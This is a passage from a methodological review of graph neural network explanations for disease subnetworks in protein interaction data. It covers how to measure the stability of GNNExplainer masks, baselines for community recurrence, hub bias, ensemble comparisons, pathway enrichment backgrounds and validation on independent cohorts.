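| Order of proteins in community detection | Edge weights |
| Initial mask | Classifier and the patients in each sample |
| Graphs drawn | Classifier and initial mask |
| Starting weights and training order | Training patients, initial mask and the patients in each sample |
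| Training patients | All random settings |

Ten repeats per row are enough to show large differences. The run with no changes should return exactly the same subnetworks, and if it doesn't, some randomness is still uncontrolled. Changing an early step affects every later step, so the training row measures the total effect of a new classifier on the subnetworks.

Keeping the initial mask fixed while changing the draws can be difficult because one seed (the number that determines a sequence of random values) may control both. Saving the initial mask and the list of sampled patients avoids this problem. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) isolates the explainer's own randomness by setting the seeds of two software libraries before every call to the explainer and comparing eight runs per input on the same trained model. The main limitation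 the paper gives is that it trained each model with only one seed.

For the last row, it helps to control how many patients differ between training sets. Two random training sets of 400 patients from a group of 500 share 320 patients on average, so similar results from them are weak evidence of how the method would do on new people. *Importance of feature selection stability in the classifier evaluation* uses a form of cross-validation in which any two training sets differ by exactly *p* samples. Repeating the procedure with 5, 25 and 100 patients replaced would show how quickly the subnetworks change as the overlap shrinks.

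Stability can also mean resistance to small changes in the graph, as in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*. In a PPI network, such changes could be removing a few interactions or slightly moving the confidence cutoff.

Changing one factor at a time can miss interactions between factors. The initial mask may matter a lot for a classifier that can rely on any of several interchangeable proteins, but hardly at all for another. Training five classifiers and learning five masks for each covers this case. The 25 masks form 300 pairs, of which 50 explain the same classifier and 250 explain different ones. If the top subnetworks overlap by 0.6 on average within a classifier and by 0.2 between classifiers, most of the disagreement comes from training. If both averages are 0.2, the explainer is unstable even on a fixed model, and retraining adds little disagreement.

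A comparison like this also shows which repeats are worth the computing time. *Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the reliability of GNNs, though not for explanations. Across 24 PPI networks from different tissues, results had a standard deviation of 0.0305 between networks but only 0.0104 between training runs on the same network. With those figures, training ten models per network instead of one would reduce the standard error of the overall average by only about 5 percent, while adding networks would reduce it much more. For a patient classifier, training runs could easily be the larger source of variation, which is a reason to measure both sources before running hundreds of repeats.

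### Comparing two masks

Rank correlation measures whether two masks put the proteins in the same order. Spearman's version gives each protein a rank in both masks and uses the difference, $d_v$, between the two:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_v d_v^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of proteins and no two are tied. The result is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

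Every protein counts equally, although a disease researcher mostly cares about the top of the list. On a network of 4,780 proteins, this can be very misleading:

| Change from one mask to the other | Rank correlation | Proteins in both top-50 lists |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1–50 swap places with ranks 51–100 | 0.99999 | 0 |
| The top 50 stay the same and all the others are in random order | 0.03 | 50 |

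Reporting both the overlap of the top 50 proteins and the rank correlation shows which situation applies. Two random lists of 50 would share about 0.5 proteins on average.

Measures based on the mask values themselves have a different problem. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) defines stability as the agreement between repeated explanations of the same input and model. For edge masks $s_1$ and $s_2$, the similarity of two runs is

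$$1 - \frac{\lVert \hat s_1 - \hat s_2 \rVert_2}{2}$$

and the stability score is the average over pairs of runs. The hats presumably mean that each mask is first scaled to length 1. Now take two completely unrelated masks whose values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Their similarity is about 0.86, because both are mostly a constant. GNN-SubNet's masks are fairly flat, so they could get a high score this way even if the order of the proteins were random. Rank correlation is safer here.

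### Comparing the top subnetworks

Jaccard overlap is the number of proteins in both subnetworks divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose two runs on a network of 200 genes each return a subnetwork of eight, with two genes in common. Together the subnetworks contain 14 different genes, so the Jaccard overlap is 2/14, or 0.14. Two random groups of eight would share $8 \times 8/200 = 0.32$ genes on average, and would share two or more about 3.5 percent of the time. The overlap is larger than chance would usually produce, but the subnetwork is not reproducible, because 12 of the 14 genes appear in only one of the runs.

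The 3.5 percent applies to a single comparison. Ten runs give 45 pairs, so even ten random groups would produce one or two pairs with an overlap this large. The average overlap across all pairs is therefore a better summary than the largest overlap.

Some measures correct for chance directly. For two lists of the same length $k$ with $r$ genes in common, the Nogueira measure, one of three in *Importance of feature selection stability in the classifier evaluation*, reduces to

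$$\frac{r - k^2/n}{k - k^2/n}$$

which is 0 on average for random lists and 1 for identical ones. In the example it is $1.68/7.68$, or 0.22.

Randomly chosen genes are too weak a baseline for judging whether subnetworks recur, because the procedure selects whole communities of genes. Suppose the PPI network always splits into the same 100 communities and the mask ranks them at random. The top-ranked communities from any two runs then have either all their proteins in common or none. The chance that some community comes first at least twice is 37 percent in ten runs and over 99 percent in thirty. A few recurrences are therefore expected even from a meaningless mask.

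Milchi's 38-protein group recurred across different classifiers, different masks and three ways of obtaining a global mask, but all of these runs used the same patients and the same PPI network. The group may recur because the model relies on it, or because its proteins interact so densely that almost any mask would keep them together. The uniform and shuffled masks described earlier would help distinguish these explanations.

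Jaccard overlap also penalises differences in size. If one run returns four proteins and another returns 38 that include all four, the overlap is only 0.11. Dividing the number of shared proteins by the size of the smaller group gives 1, which shows that one subnetwork contains the other. It also helps to compare the top subnetwork from one run with every community from the next and record the best match. If the best match has an overlap of 0.9 but ranks fifth, the grouping is stable and only the ranking has changed.

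### Comparing whole divisions of the network

The adjusted Rand index compares two complete sets of communities. It looks at every pair of proteins and counts those that are together in both divisions. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the community sizes in the two divisions, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of proteins in both community $i$ of the first and community $j$ of the second, then

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\tfrac12(P+Q) - E}, \qquad P=\sum_i \binom{a_i}{2},\quad Q=\sum_j \binom{b_j}{2},\quad E = \frac{PQ}{\binom n2}$$

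$P$ and $Q$ count the pairs that are together in each division, and $E$ is the number expected to be together in both by chance. Identical divisions score 1, and unrelated ones score 0 on average.

In the seven-protein network from the section on communities, one run might return ABC and DEFX, and another ABCX and DEF. Each division has nine pairs of proteins in the same community, and six of these pairs are the same in both. There are 21 pairs in total, so $E$ is $9 \times 9/21$, or 3.86. The index is therefore $(6-3.86)/(9-3.86)$, or 0.42. Moving one protein lowers the score this much because the network is so small.

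In a large network, by contrast, the index could stay above 0.99 even if an eight-protein subnetwork broke up completely, because a community of eight contains only 28 pairs and a community of 500 contains 124,750. The index also ignores the ranking. It is useful for checking the community detection step, but it can't replace a comparison of the top subnetworks.

### Unstable explanations of perfect classifiers

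Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) found in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* that explanations varied even when the classifiers were perfect. So weak classifiers, which have learned little for an explainer to find, cannot be the only cause of unstable masks.

Three types of GNN, including GIN, were trained to distinguish two kinds of 300-node random graph. Erdős–Rényi graphs place edges at random, while Barabási–Albert graphs grow by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones, which creates hubs. In a second set of tasks, the models had to classify graphs by how much of a real network's structure remained after random rewiring. These tasks used four real networks, including a human PPI network with 4,099 proteins and 13,355 interactions, and 100 graphs for each of three levels of rewiring.

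Every node had four features: its degree (number of edges), the average degree of its neighbours, its clustering coefficient (how many of its neighbours are linked to each other) and its core number (how deep it lies in the densely connected part of the graph). GNNExplainer's feature mask gave each feature an importance. All the models reached 100 percent accuracy, but the importances changed with the number of layers, the size of the node representations and the random seed. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov call some of the changes between seeds "quite extreme". Degree often didn't dominate in the first task, although they had expected it to.

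Other features also separate the two kinds of graph, which may explain why degree does not dominate. If each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph brings three edges, as the settings suggest, practically every node has a core number of 3, while core numbers vary in the random graphs. Neighbours also have a higher average degree in a graph with hubs. A model can reach 100 percent with any of these features, so the seed may determine which one it learns to use.

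That would make the models unstable rather than the explainer. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge both possibilities. Their comparison can't separate the two, but learning several masks for each trained model would have. They also scored four features rather than thousands of proteins, so their results are weak evidence of how much a patient mask would vary. But the results do show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee stability, so a better classifier may not be enough to fix GNN-SubNet.

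Results for another method suggest that stability depends heavily on the combination of data and model. *GRAFT* (2026) selects the features that matter most to a GNN over a whole dataset and compares the selections from different seeds. The Jaccard overlap was 1.00 for a GIN on one dataset, 0.90 for a GCN on another and 0.11 for an attention-based GNN on a third. A good result from one study therefore can't replace a test on the data being analysed.

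### Stable gene lists in breast cancer

Cancer researchers knew of this problem long before GNNs. Several groups have published lists of genes that predict breast cancer outcomes, and the lists share few genes. In *Stability of feature selection utilizing Graph Convolutional Neural Network*, Chereda, Leha and Beißbarth examined whether a GNN that uses a molecular network selects genes more consistently. They explained its predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output back through the layers and divides it among the inputs.

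In *Explaining decisions of graph convolutional neural networks for analyses of molecular subnetworks*, Chereda (2022) compared LRP with SHAP and other machine-learning methods for selecting genes. SHAP credits each gene with its average contribution across many combinations of genes. LRP gave the most stable selection. One likely reason is that it doesn't start from a random mask, so the same model and patient always give the same scores. Combining the scores of all patients also removes the need to sample graphs. The remaining variation comes from the patients, the training and the step that turns scores into groups.

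Subnetworks from SHAP had higher permutation importance than those from LRP, meaning that shuffling their genes' values among patients reduced the model's performance more. LRP's subnetworks for individual patients were much better connected, while SHAP's consisted mainly of single genes. Chereda regards the connected subnetworks as easier to interpret, which is reasonable, but their connectedness is not evidence that the model relies on them more.

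### Averaging more runs

The simplest remedy is to average masks from many random starts. If single-run masks for the same classifier have a correlation of $r$ with each other, and the runs are independent, two averages of $k$ runs each have an expected correlation of about

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

| Two single runs | Two averages of 10 runs | Two averages of 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
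| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Here $r$ is the correlation of the mask values, not their ranks. An analyst can measure $r$ from a few runs and use it to estimate how many more are needed. The ten runs that GNN-SubNet's documentation recommends may be more than enough or far too few.

Averaging only removes the variation that the runs sample. Averaging fifty masks for each of two GINs can give two very precise but completely different explanations. A disease researcher can solve this by averaging over several classifiers, leaving out any that perform at chance level. The average then describes what GINs trained on these data tend to use, rather than explaining any single GIN.

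### Consensus communities

An analyst can combine the communities instead of averaging the masks. For every pair of proteins, the analyst records the share of runs in which both fall in the same community, drops the pairs below a threshold and looks for communities among the rest. The kidney network has about 11.4 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can handle.

In the seven-protein network, suppose X joins ABC in four of ten runs and DEF in the other six. A threshold of 0.8 keeps the two triangles and leaves X on its own. This is more informative than either single result because it separates the reliable groups from a protein whose place is uncertain.

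A lower threshold can create groups that appear in hardly any run. Suppose A and B are together without C in four of ten runs, B and C are together without A in another four, and all three are together in the last two. A and B are then together in 60 percent of runs, as are B and C. With a threshold of 0.5, the consensus group is ABC, although only 20 percent of runs contained it. Reporting how often each whole group appeared makes such groups easy to spot.

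Consensus also favours groups held together by PPI edges, whether or not the mask contributed to the grouping. It does not assess the ranking, so the analyst still has to record how often each consensus group, or a close match, ranked first.

### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap imitates the effect of studying different patients. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the existing one, with replacement, so some patients appear several times and others not at all. With 500 patients, each new dataset contains about 316 distinct patients. The analyst repeats the whole procedure on each dataset, from training the network to detecting communities, and reports the range of results. A protein whose rank varies from 3 to 40 across the middle 95 percent of runs is a much better candidate than one whose rank varies from 3 to 2,000.

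An interval's meaning depends on what the analyst resamples. *KG-bench* gives 95 percent intervals for the importance of different kinds of node in a drug-repurposing network, based on resampling GNNExplainer's explanations 1,000 times. One interval runs from 0.384 to 0.384. It can be this narrow because the resampling left the trained model and the explanations unchanged. The interval therefore shows how precisely the sampled explanations determine their own average, but not what would happen if the model were retrained.

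A full bootstrap takes far more computation. With 100 datasets, ten explainer runs for each and ten patients per sample, the classifier has to process three million patient graphs for the masks alone. Most people could run ten datasets, but the estimates would be rough. A subnetwork that returns in 6 of 10 has a true rate between 26 and 88 percent, compared with roughly 50 to 70 percent for one that returns in 60 of 100.

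The analyst also has to set aside the test patients before resampling. Otherwise copies of the same patient can appear in both the training and test data, and the classifiers will look more accurate than they are.

### Fixing the seed

Fixing the random seed, as Milchi recommends, makes a run repeatable, at least on the same software and hardware. Other researchers can then check that the published subnetwork came from the published code. But a fixed seed doesn't make the method more stable. If ten seeds give ten different subnetworks, reporting the result from only one hides that variation.

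Milchi also suggests tuning the seed to find the best starting values, which could make matters worse. If 20 seeds are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best will still score about 1.9 standard deviations above the average and look like a real improvement. Anyone who selects a seed this way should at least score it again on patients not used in the selection.

Starting every protein at a mask value of 0.5 removes this source of variation more neatly, because it requires no seed. Two exactly interchangeable proteins would then get equal values, but real proteins are rarely that alike. The one with a tiny advantage would be selected in every run, and the other would always be missing. Because the runs would agree perfectly, its absence would look well founded.

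### Stable results that do not describe the model

Agreement between runs shows only that something consistent produces the result, and that need not be the classifier. A list of the 50 proteins with the most interactions would be identical in every run and for every classifier, including one that had learned nothing. *GRAFT* gives a similar example, in which picking the most frequent features always has a Jaccard overlap of 1.00 across seeds because the method doesn't use the model.

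Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov may have found a subtler case. They were surprised to see similar patterns of importance for the internet, an airport network, human proteins and a network of trust between users, although these networks differ greatly. The models may have used the same features for all four, but a bias in the explainer or the GNN architecture would produce the same agreement.

A mask that varies between runs may still be faithful, since the runs may be alternating between two interchangeable pathways in the model. An analyst can test this by keeping only one subnetwork's measurements and setting the rest to their averages, then doing the same for the other subnetwork. If each preserves most of the predictions, and clearly more than random groups of similar size and connectivity do, the model has two sources of the same information and the report should include both. If neither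 does better than the random groups, the differences between runs are probably noise, and averaging more runs will make the mask more repeatable without making it explain the model.

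## Judging whether a subnetwork says something about the disease

A subnetwork can pass every faithfulness test and appear in every run, yet have little to do with kidney cancer. Those tests show that the classifier relies on certain proteins, but not why the proteins differ between the two groups of patients. The reason depends partly on who is in the comparison group.

### What the comparison group rewards

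The kidney classifier separates kidney tumours from tumours of other organs. A kidney tumour grows from kidney cells and still makes many of the proteins that healthy kidney cells make, so the model can succeed just by recognising the organ. Three invented proteins illustrate the problem:

| Protein | Level in kidney tumours | In healthy kidney | In other tumours | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
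| A | 9 | 9 | 2 | Marks kidney tissue |
| B | 9 | 3 | 3 | Changes in kidney cancer |
| C | 9 | 3 | 9 | Changes in many cancers |

The classifier can use A and B equally well, although A has nothing to do with the disease. C may be essential to the cancer, but it doesn't help the classifier because its level is the same in both groups. A low mask value for C is therefore no evidence against its role in kidney cancer.

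Measurements from healthy kidney tissue would distinguish a disease signal from tissue identity without any retraining. GNN-SubNet's top-ranked subnetwork needs this check because three of its eight genes are *HOX* genes, which help set the position of tissues along the body in the embryo. Adult tissues often keep characteristic patterns of *HOX* activity, so tissue identity is an obvious alternative explanation. Some *HOX* genes also play a part in cancer, so the subnetwork may still be relevant to the disease.

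Comparing tumours with healthy tissue from the same organ removes this shortcut but creates another. Tumours usually contain more dividing cells and a different mix of cell types, so the model may learn general signs of growth that would appear in almost any cancer.

*Explaining decisions of graph convolutional neural networks* (Chereda, Bleckmann and colleagues, 2021) compared 393 breast cancer patients whose cancer spread to distant organs within five years with 576 who had no such spread and a last follow-up between five and ten years. This comparison is closer to what a doctor wants to know. But the data came from ten public datasets, so if metastasis was more common in some than in others, a model could partly learn which laboratory had processed the sample. The researchers normalised the datasets together, which reduces this risk but may not remove it.

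### Tests with a planted answer

Researchers who create synthetic data choose which nodes determine the class, so they know what a good explanation should find. The preprint *Disease subnetwork detection with GNN-SubNet* (2022) uses both synthetic datasets and tumour data. Recovering the chosen nodes shows that a method can work, but the signal in a real tumour may be much less clear.

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) compared four explainers on planted signals: saliency, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Saliency measures how much the model's output changes when a node's value changes slightly. Integrated gradients adds up these effects along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

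The researchers used small artificial graphs of 8 to 12 nodes and planted four kinds of signal: a single node, a hub with its neighbours, a connected module, and a cascade whose signal grows along a chain. They generated 300 graphs for each kind and trained a GNN with three layers and average pooling, which classified the test graphs perfectly. They then measured how much of each explanation's total importance fell on the planted nodes in 20 test graphs. A uniform mask provides a useful baseline:

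| Planted signal | Uniform mask | Saliency | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single node (1 of 8) | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Hub and neighbours (10 nodes in all) | depends on the number of neighbours | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Module (5 of 12) | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Cascade (5 of 12) | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

GNNExplainer was only slightly better than the uniform mask on the three signals where the comparison is possible. It ranked a planted node first in 90 to 100 percent of graphs, but the average planted node scored only 1.3 to 1.4 times as high as the average other node. A mask this flat would have little effect on the communities in GNN-SubNet, although fitting one mask to many graphs might sharpen the differences.

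Higgins and colleagues also counted how often at least one planted node was among the top five. This test is very easy for the module and the cascade, because a random ranking of 12 nodes, 5 of them planted, would pass it 97 percent of the time.

The large advantage of integrated gradients and LRP may be partly due to the design of the test graphs. Both methods tend to give more importance to nodes with input values further from 0, and the planted nodes had such values. In the hub graphs, the centre had a value of about 0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other, its neighbours had values of about 2 and −2, and the background nodes varied around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the hub had four neighbours, scoring each node by the absolute size of its value, without any model, would put about 88 percent of the importance on the planted nodes. Important proteins in a patient need not have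 such extreme values.

An explanation can be close to useless even when the classifier performs well above chance. In a second experiment, Higgins and colleagues compared several versions of LRP on the single-node task, this time with a model that was right only 80 percent of the time. The version in the table above put 0.16 of its importance on the planted node, down from 0.65. That is barely more than the uniform mask put there.

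Some laboratory data also have a known cause. Chereda and colleagues used 39 pairs of samples from human blood vessel cells, with one sample in each pair treated with TNF-alpha, a protein that triggers inflammation. An explanation of a classifier trained on these samples should include genes that respond to TNF-alpha. This is a more realistic test than a 12-node graph, though a strong treatment in one cell type is much simpler than cancer.

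### Highly connected proteins in breast cancer

Higgins and colleagues then trained a GNN to separate 1,109 breast tumour samples from 113 samples of adjacent normal tissue. They used the 100,000 highest-confidence STRING interactions from physical experiments. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.897 on validation data.

They chose four well-known cancer genes, *TP53*, *BRCA1*, *ESR1* and *MYC*, and treated each gene and its direct neighbours as a group. The enrichment ratio is the average importance inside the group divided by the average outside it. The AUC is the chance that a random protein inside the group scores higher than a random one outside:

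| Explainer | Enrichment ratio | AUC | Top-50 proteins in the *MYC* group (5.3 expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 2.0–2.8 | 0.56–0.60 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.4–11.2 | 0.26–0.29 | 24 |
| LRP | 0.6–2.9 | 0.37–0.39 | 9 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.1–0.3 | 0.35–0.36 | 9 |

Integrated gradients had the highest enrichment ratios but the lowest AUCs, so a few proteins near the cancer genes must have had extremely high scores, while most of the others nearby scored lower than proteins elsewhere. GNNExplainer gave these groups less importance than the rest of the network by both measures.

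The groups are a loose standard for what counts as relevant. The *TP53* group has 2,056 members, and probably not all of them matter in breast cancer. Highly connected proteins are also more likely to be neighbours of *TP53*, so an explainer could do well just by favouring hubs.

The paper's main finding is an "eye-of-the-storm" pattern, in which importance is low at the cancer gene, highest among its direct neighbours, and lower again further away. Integrated gradients gave all four cancer genes a score of exactly 0, which may have a technical cause. With a baseline of 0, the method gives a score of 0 to any node whose input is 0, so missing measurements entered as zeros would produce the same result. Saliency does not have this property, and it gave *TP53* and *ESR1* scores well above 0. Checking the input values for the four genes would show whether this explains their scores.

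Higgins and colleagues turned the pattern into a hub score, which divides the average importance one and two steps from a protein by the average importance further away. They then combined the rankings from several explainers. Among about 11,000 proteins, the combined score ranked *TP53* 5th, *ESR1* 70th, *BRCA1* 149th and *MYC* 151st. Tuning the weights moved *BRCA1* to 72nd and *MYC* to 54th. But they designed the score after seeing the pattern around these four genes, and they seem to have tuned it on them too. It would be fairer to test the score on cancer genes that weren't used to design it.

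The combined score also doesn't remove hub bias. Higgins and colleagues report that the number of interactions explains only 2.3 percent of the variance in the combined score, compared with 19.6 percent for integrated gradients. Those figures measure how well a straight line fits the scores, and a few huge scores can make the fit poor (*TP53* scored 983 and *BRCA1* 28). Researchers use the score to rank proteins, so its rank correlation with the number of interactions matters more. That correlation was 0.69 before tuning and 0.79 after, about the same as the 0.72 for integrated gradients.

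After a correction for the number of interactions, *TP53* stayed in 5th place, but *MYC* fell from 151st to 869th on the untuned score. A list sorted by number of interactions alone would be a useful baseline, because it would presumably also put *TP53* near the top. Higgins and colleagues themselves call for controls matched for number of interactions.

With GNNExplainer, proteins with more interactions tended to have lower hub scores. Hub bias can therefore raise or lower the scores of highly connected proteins, and an analyst should measure it for the model and explainer in use.

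### Ensemble-GNN and the missing comparison

A subnetwork that captures something about the disease should help predict it. Ensemble-GNN is the main attempt to use the subnetworks this way. It trains GNNs on GNN-SubNet's communities and has them vote on each patient. For the breast cancer test, Pfeifer and colleagues placed gene expression data for 981 patients on a PPI network of 8,469 genes from the Human Protein Reference Database. Of the patients, 499 had the luminal A subtype and 482 had others.

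Tenfold cross-validation, which tests each tenth of the patients on models trained on the rest, gave these results:

| Method | Balanced accuracy ± standard error |
|---|---|
| Single GIN on the whole network | 0.52 ± 0.012 |
| Ensemble of GINs on subnetworks | 0.86 ± 0.012 |
| Single ChebNet on the whole network | 0.90 ± 0.009 |
| Ensemble of ChebNets on subnetworks | 0.90 ± 0.011 |
| Random forest without a network | 0.90 ± 0.011 |

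Because the mask came from the near-chance single GIN, something else probably caused most of the rise from 0.52 to 0.86.

Besides the difficulty of pooling over thousands of nodes, Pfeifer and colleagues point to oversmoothing, in which their GIN's five layers can make the nodes' representations too similar. ChebNet had only one graph layer. They say a firm conclusion would need more research. Either cause would also make random subnetworks work better than the whole network if they were small enough.

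Voting could explain much of the improvement too. If 31 models are each right 60 percent of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right about 87 percent of the time. Models trained on the same patients make related errors, so the real benefit would be smaller. Still, an ensemble can be accurate even if none of its subnetworks is especially informative.

The labels may also make the task easy. As Chereda and colleagues explain, researchers commonly define breast cancer subtypes by the expression of 50 genes, using a classifier called PAM50. If the labels in this dataset came from PAM50, the models were predicting one summary of gene expression from other gene expression data. Many genes vary together with those 50, so even a random group of genes could predict the labels well.

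The paper therefore needs a comparison with an ensemble trained on random subnetworks. The random subnetworks should match the real ones in number and size, have similar numbers of interactions per protein, and use the same patients for training and testing. If random ensembles averaged 0.85, the choice of subnetworks would have contributed almost nothing. If they averaged 0.70, the communities would contain something useful, and a further comparison with communities from a uniform mask would test whether the node mask had contributed. With 19 random ensembles, the real one would beat them all by luck only 5 percent of the time.

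Pfeifer and colleagues don't report whether they found the subnetworks separately for each set of training patients. Using all 981 patients would have let the test patients influence the choice of subnetworks. The effect was probably small here because the mask contained so little information, but it could be serious with a better classifier.

They also tested federated learning, in which hospitals share trained models instead of patient data. They divided the patients among three simulated hospitals and repeated the experiment five times. Combining the hospitals' GIN ensembles raised balanced accuracy from 0.81 to 0.85 on each hospital's own test patients and from 0.78 to 0.83 on a common test set. For ChebNet, it rose from 0.85 to 0.87 and from 0.87 to 0.88, respectively. More models and more patients evidently helped, but these results add no evidence about the subnetworks.

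### Held-out prediction and matched random groups

The easiest way to check a single subnetwork is to test whether its measurements predict the disease in patients whose data weren't used to find it. The analyst trains a simple classifier on the subnetwork's proteins in the training patients and applies it to the test patients. A subnetwork that fails this check is a poor candidate, unless its proteins matter only in combination with proteins outside it.

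Passing is weak evidence, because large groups of proteins can predict well even when each protein differs only slightly. Suppose that every protein's level differs between the two groups of patients by half a standard deviation, and that proteins vary independently within each group. A classifier that adds up their levels then has these accuracies:

| Number of proteins | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
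| 4 | 69% |
| 8 | 76% |
| 38 | 94% |

Real proteins vary together, so each extra one adds less information. A small, well-chosen group can still predict well. Ellrott, Wong and colleagues (2025) built classifiers for 106 cancer subtypes from The Cancer Genome Atlas, using small numbers of features from five types of molecular data. Good prediction from eight genes is therefore not remarkable in itself.

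The next check is to compare the subnetwork with, say, 999 random groups matched for size, connectedness, number of interactions and roughly how much their protein levels vary between patients. If the subnetwork reaches an accuracy of 0.88 and 200 of the random groups do at least as well, its accuracy is no reason to single it out. Unlike the earlier replacement test, this check doesn't measure how much the trained GNN relies on the subnetwork, so a subnetwork can do well here even if the GNN doesn't use it, or badly even if it does.

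### Rewiring the network

Random groups test the choice of proteins. To test whether the recorded interactions matter, the analyst rewires the network by picking two edges at random, such as A–B and C–D, and replacing them with A–D and C–B. The analyst repeats this many times, skipping any swap that would duplicate an edge. Every protein keeps its number of interactions but gets different partners. The analyst then trains a new classifier on the rewired network and repeats the whole procedure.

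If the same proteins rank highest in the rewired networks, their measurements and numbers of interactions are enough to explain the ranking. The proteins may still be relevant to the disease, but this gives no basis for claiming that the model learned something about how they interact. Several rewired networks are necessary because any one may keep or break important connections by chance.

Accuracy alone can't show whether a subnetwork is informative about the disease. Ke and Yu (2026), in *Knowledge-driven interpretable neural networks provide mechanistic insight*, tested PathNet, a neural network whose connections follow known biological pathways. They simulated data in which the class depended on source nodes three steps away from the target nodes used for prediction. The AUC was 0.976 with the correct graph and 0.494 with a wrong graph that had no short route from the sources to the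 targets.

When Ke and Yu randomised only some of the inner connections, the AUC was 0.979, as high as with the correct graph. Fully random graphs averaged 0.893, with a standard deviation of 0.172, because some connected the sources to the targets by chance. A model can therefore predict very well with wrong connections, and Ke and Yu warn that those connections then have no reliable biological meaning.

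In real data, the interactions may account for little of a model's accuracy. *Unsupervised construction of computational graphs for gene expression data* cites an earlier ChebNet model that used a PPI network to predict breast cancer metastasis. That model was only 1 to 2 percent better than a random forest and an ordinary neural network.

### Pathway enrichment and its background

Pathway enrichment tests whether a subnetwork contains more proteins from a known pathway than expected by chance. The expected number depends on the background, the set of genes that could have been in the subnetwork. Many tools use all human genes by default, but GNN-SubNet can select only proteins in its PPI network.

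Suppose a subnetwork of 38 proteins has 4 from a certain pathway. The pathway has 200 genes among 20,000 in the genome, and 150 of them are in the kidney network of 4,780 proteins:

| Background | Expected in the subnetwork | Chance of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All human genes | 0.4 | 0.06% |
| Proteins in the network | 1.2 | 3% |

The result looks very convincing when compared with all human genes but only mildly interesting when compared with the network. If the analyst tests 1,000 pathways, about 30 would reach the 3 percent level by chance, so the analysis also needs a correction for multiple testing.

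Even with the correct background, an enrichment test is too lenient for a community. Interacting proteins often belong to the same pathway, so almost any community in a PPI network will be enriched for something. A better test is to run the same analysis on the matched random groups, or on communities from a uniform mask, and count how often they give an equally strong result.

Higgins and colleagues tested the 100 proteins with the highest hub scores from each explainer and found a different theme for each: protein synthesis for integrated gradients, nerve signalling for saliency, and the breakdown of drugs and other foreign chemicals for LRP. The combined scores highlighted pathways known from breast cancer, such as ERBB2 and MAPK signalling. Higgins and colleagues see this as a strength, but all the lists explain the same trained model. Choosing the list with the most familiar pathways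 builds the expected answer into the method, so that list can no longer serve as independent confirmation.

### Cancer genes in the literature

Papers on GNN explanations often support their results by citing earlier studies that link the selected genes to cancer. This is weak evidence because many genes have such a link. If 60 percent of the proteins in a network appear in at least one cancer paper, a random group of eight proteins will contain about five of them on average. The chance that it contains none of them is less than 1 in 1,000.

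Databases also list more interactions for well-studied proteins, because researchers have run more experiments on them. STRING also draws on text mining of published papers. An explainer that favours hubs will therefore select well-studied proteins, and a literature search will seem to confirm the choice. Allemailem and colleagues warn that even an explanation faithful to the model may reflect how well studied the proteins are. They recommend checking whether the outside evidence overlaps with the data used to train the model.

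A literature search cannot test a method if researchers interpret every outcome as support. Ke and Yu used PathNet to predict whether breast tumours have oestrogen receptors. They say the results are more credible because earlier studies had linked many of the selected genes to oestrogen signalling or tumour growth. They present *HGS* and *HSP90AA1*, for which they found no direct link to oestrogen receptor status, as candidates for further research. Each reading is reasonable on its own, but together they leave no result that would count against the method. Ke and Yu do acknowledge that the mechanisms need experimental confirmation.

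A fairer search would set the rules in advance. Someone who doesn't know which genes the model selected could search for evidence on both the selected genes and matched random ones, counting only studies of the disease.

### Other patients and laboratory experiments

Testing on an independent cohort can show whether the result depends on one dataset. The new patients should come from other hospitals, with measurements from other laboratories. Pfeifer and colleagues simulated hospitals, but these don't qualify because all the patients came from the same prepared dataset. They acknowledge that their method may not work with real differences between hospitals.

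The analyst should fix the subnetwork, the classifier and the measure of success before looking at the new data. Running the whole procedure again on the new cohort is a separate and harder test, because the procedure has to find the same subnetwork again. For a cancer subtype, the new patients also need comparable labels. Ellrott and colleagues' public classifiers can help by assigning patients from outside The Cancer Genome Atlas to its subtypes.

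Testing on a new cohort with the same comparison group can repeat the original mistake. Protein A from the first example would separate kidney tumours from other tumours in data from any hospital. The new data should therefore include healthy kidney tissue, and preferably other kidney diseases.

Even a difference that appears in every cohort may be a consequence of the cancer rather than its cause. Allemailem and colleagues propose a checklist for explanations that covers faithfulness, stability, outside evidence and bias, though nobody has tested it empirically. In their view, an explanation that passes every item is only a well-examined hypothesis.

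Researchers can test whether a gene has a causal role by reducing its activity in kidney cancer cells and measuring whether the cells grow more slowly. Running the same test on healthy kidney cells is an important control. For example, the 38-protein group that recurred in Milchi's runs includes NOP14, NOP58 and BMS1, which help build ribosomes, the structures that make a cell's proteins. Blocking them would probably slow the growth of almost any cell, so testing only cancer cells would not show a specific role in kidney cancer.

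A negative result also needs careful interpretation, because another protein may compensate for the missing one. Testing proteins in pairs can reveal this, but a subnetwork of 38 proteins has 703 pairs, compared with 28 for one of eight.
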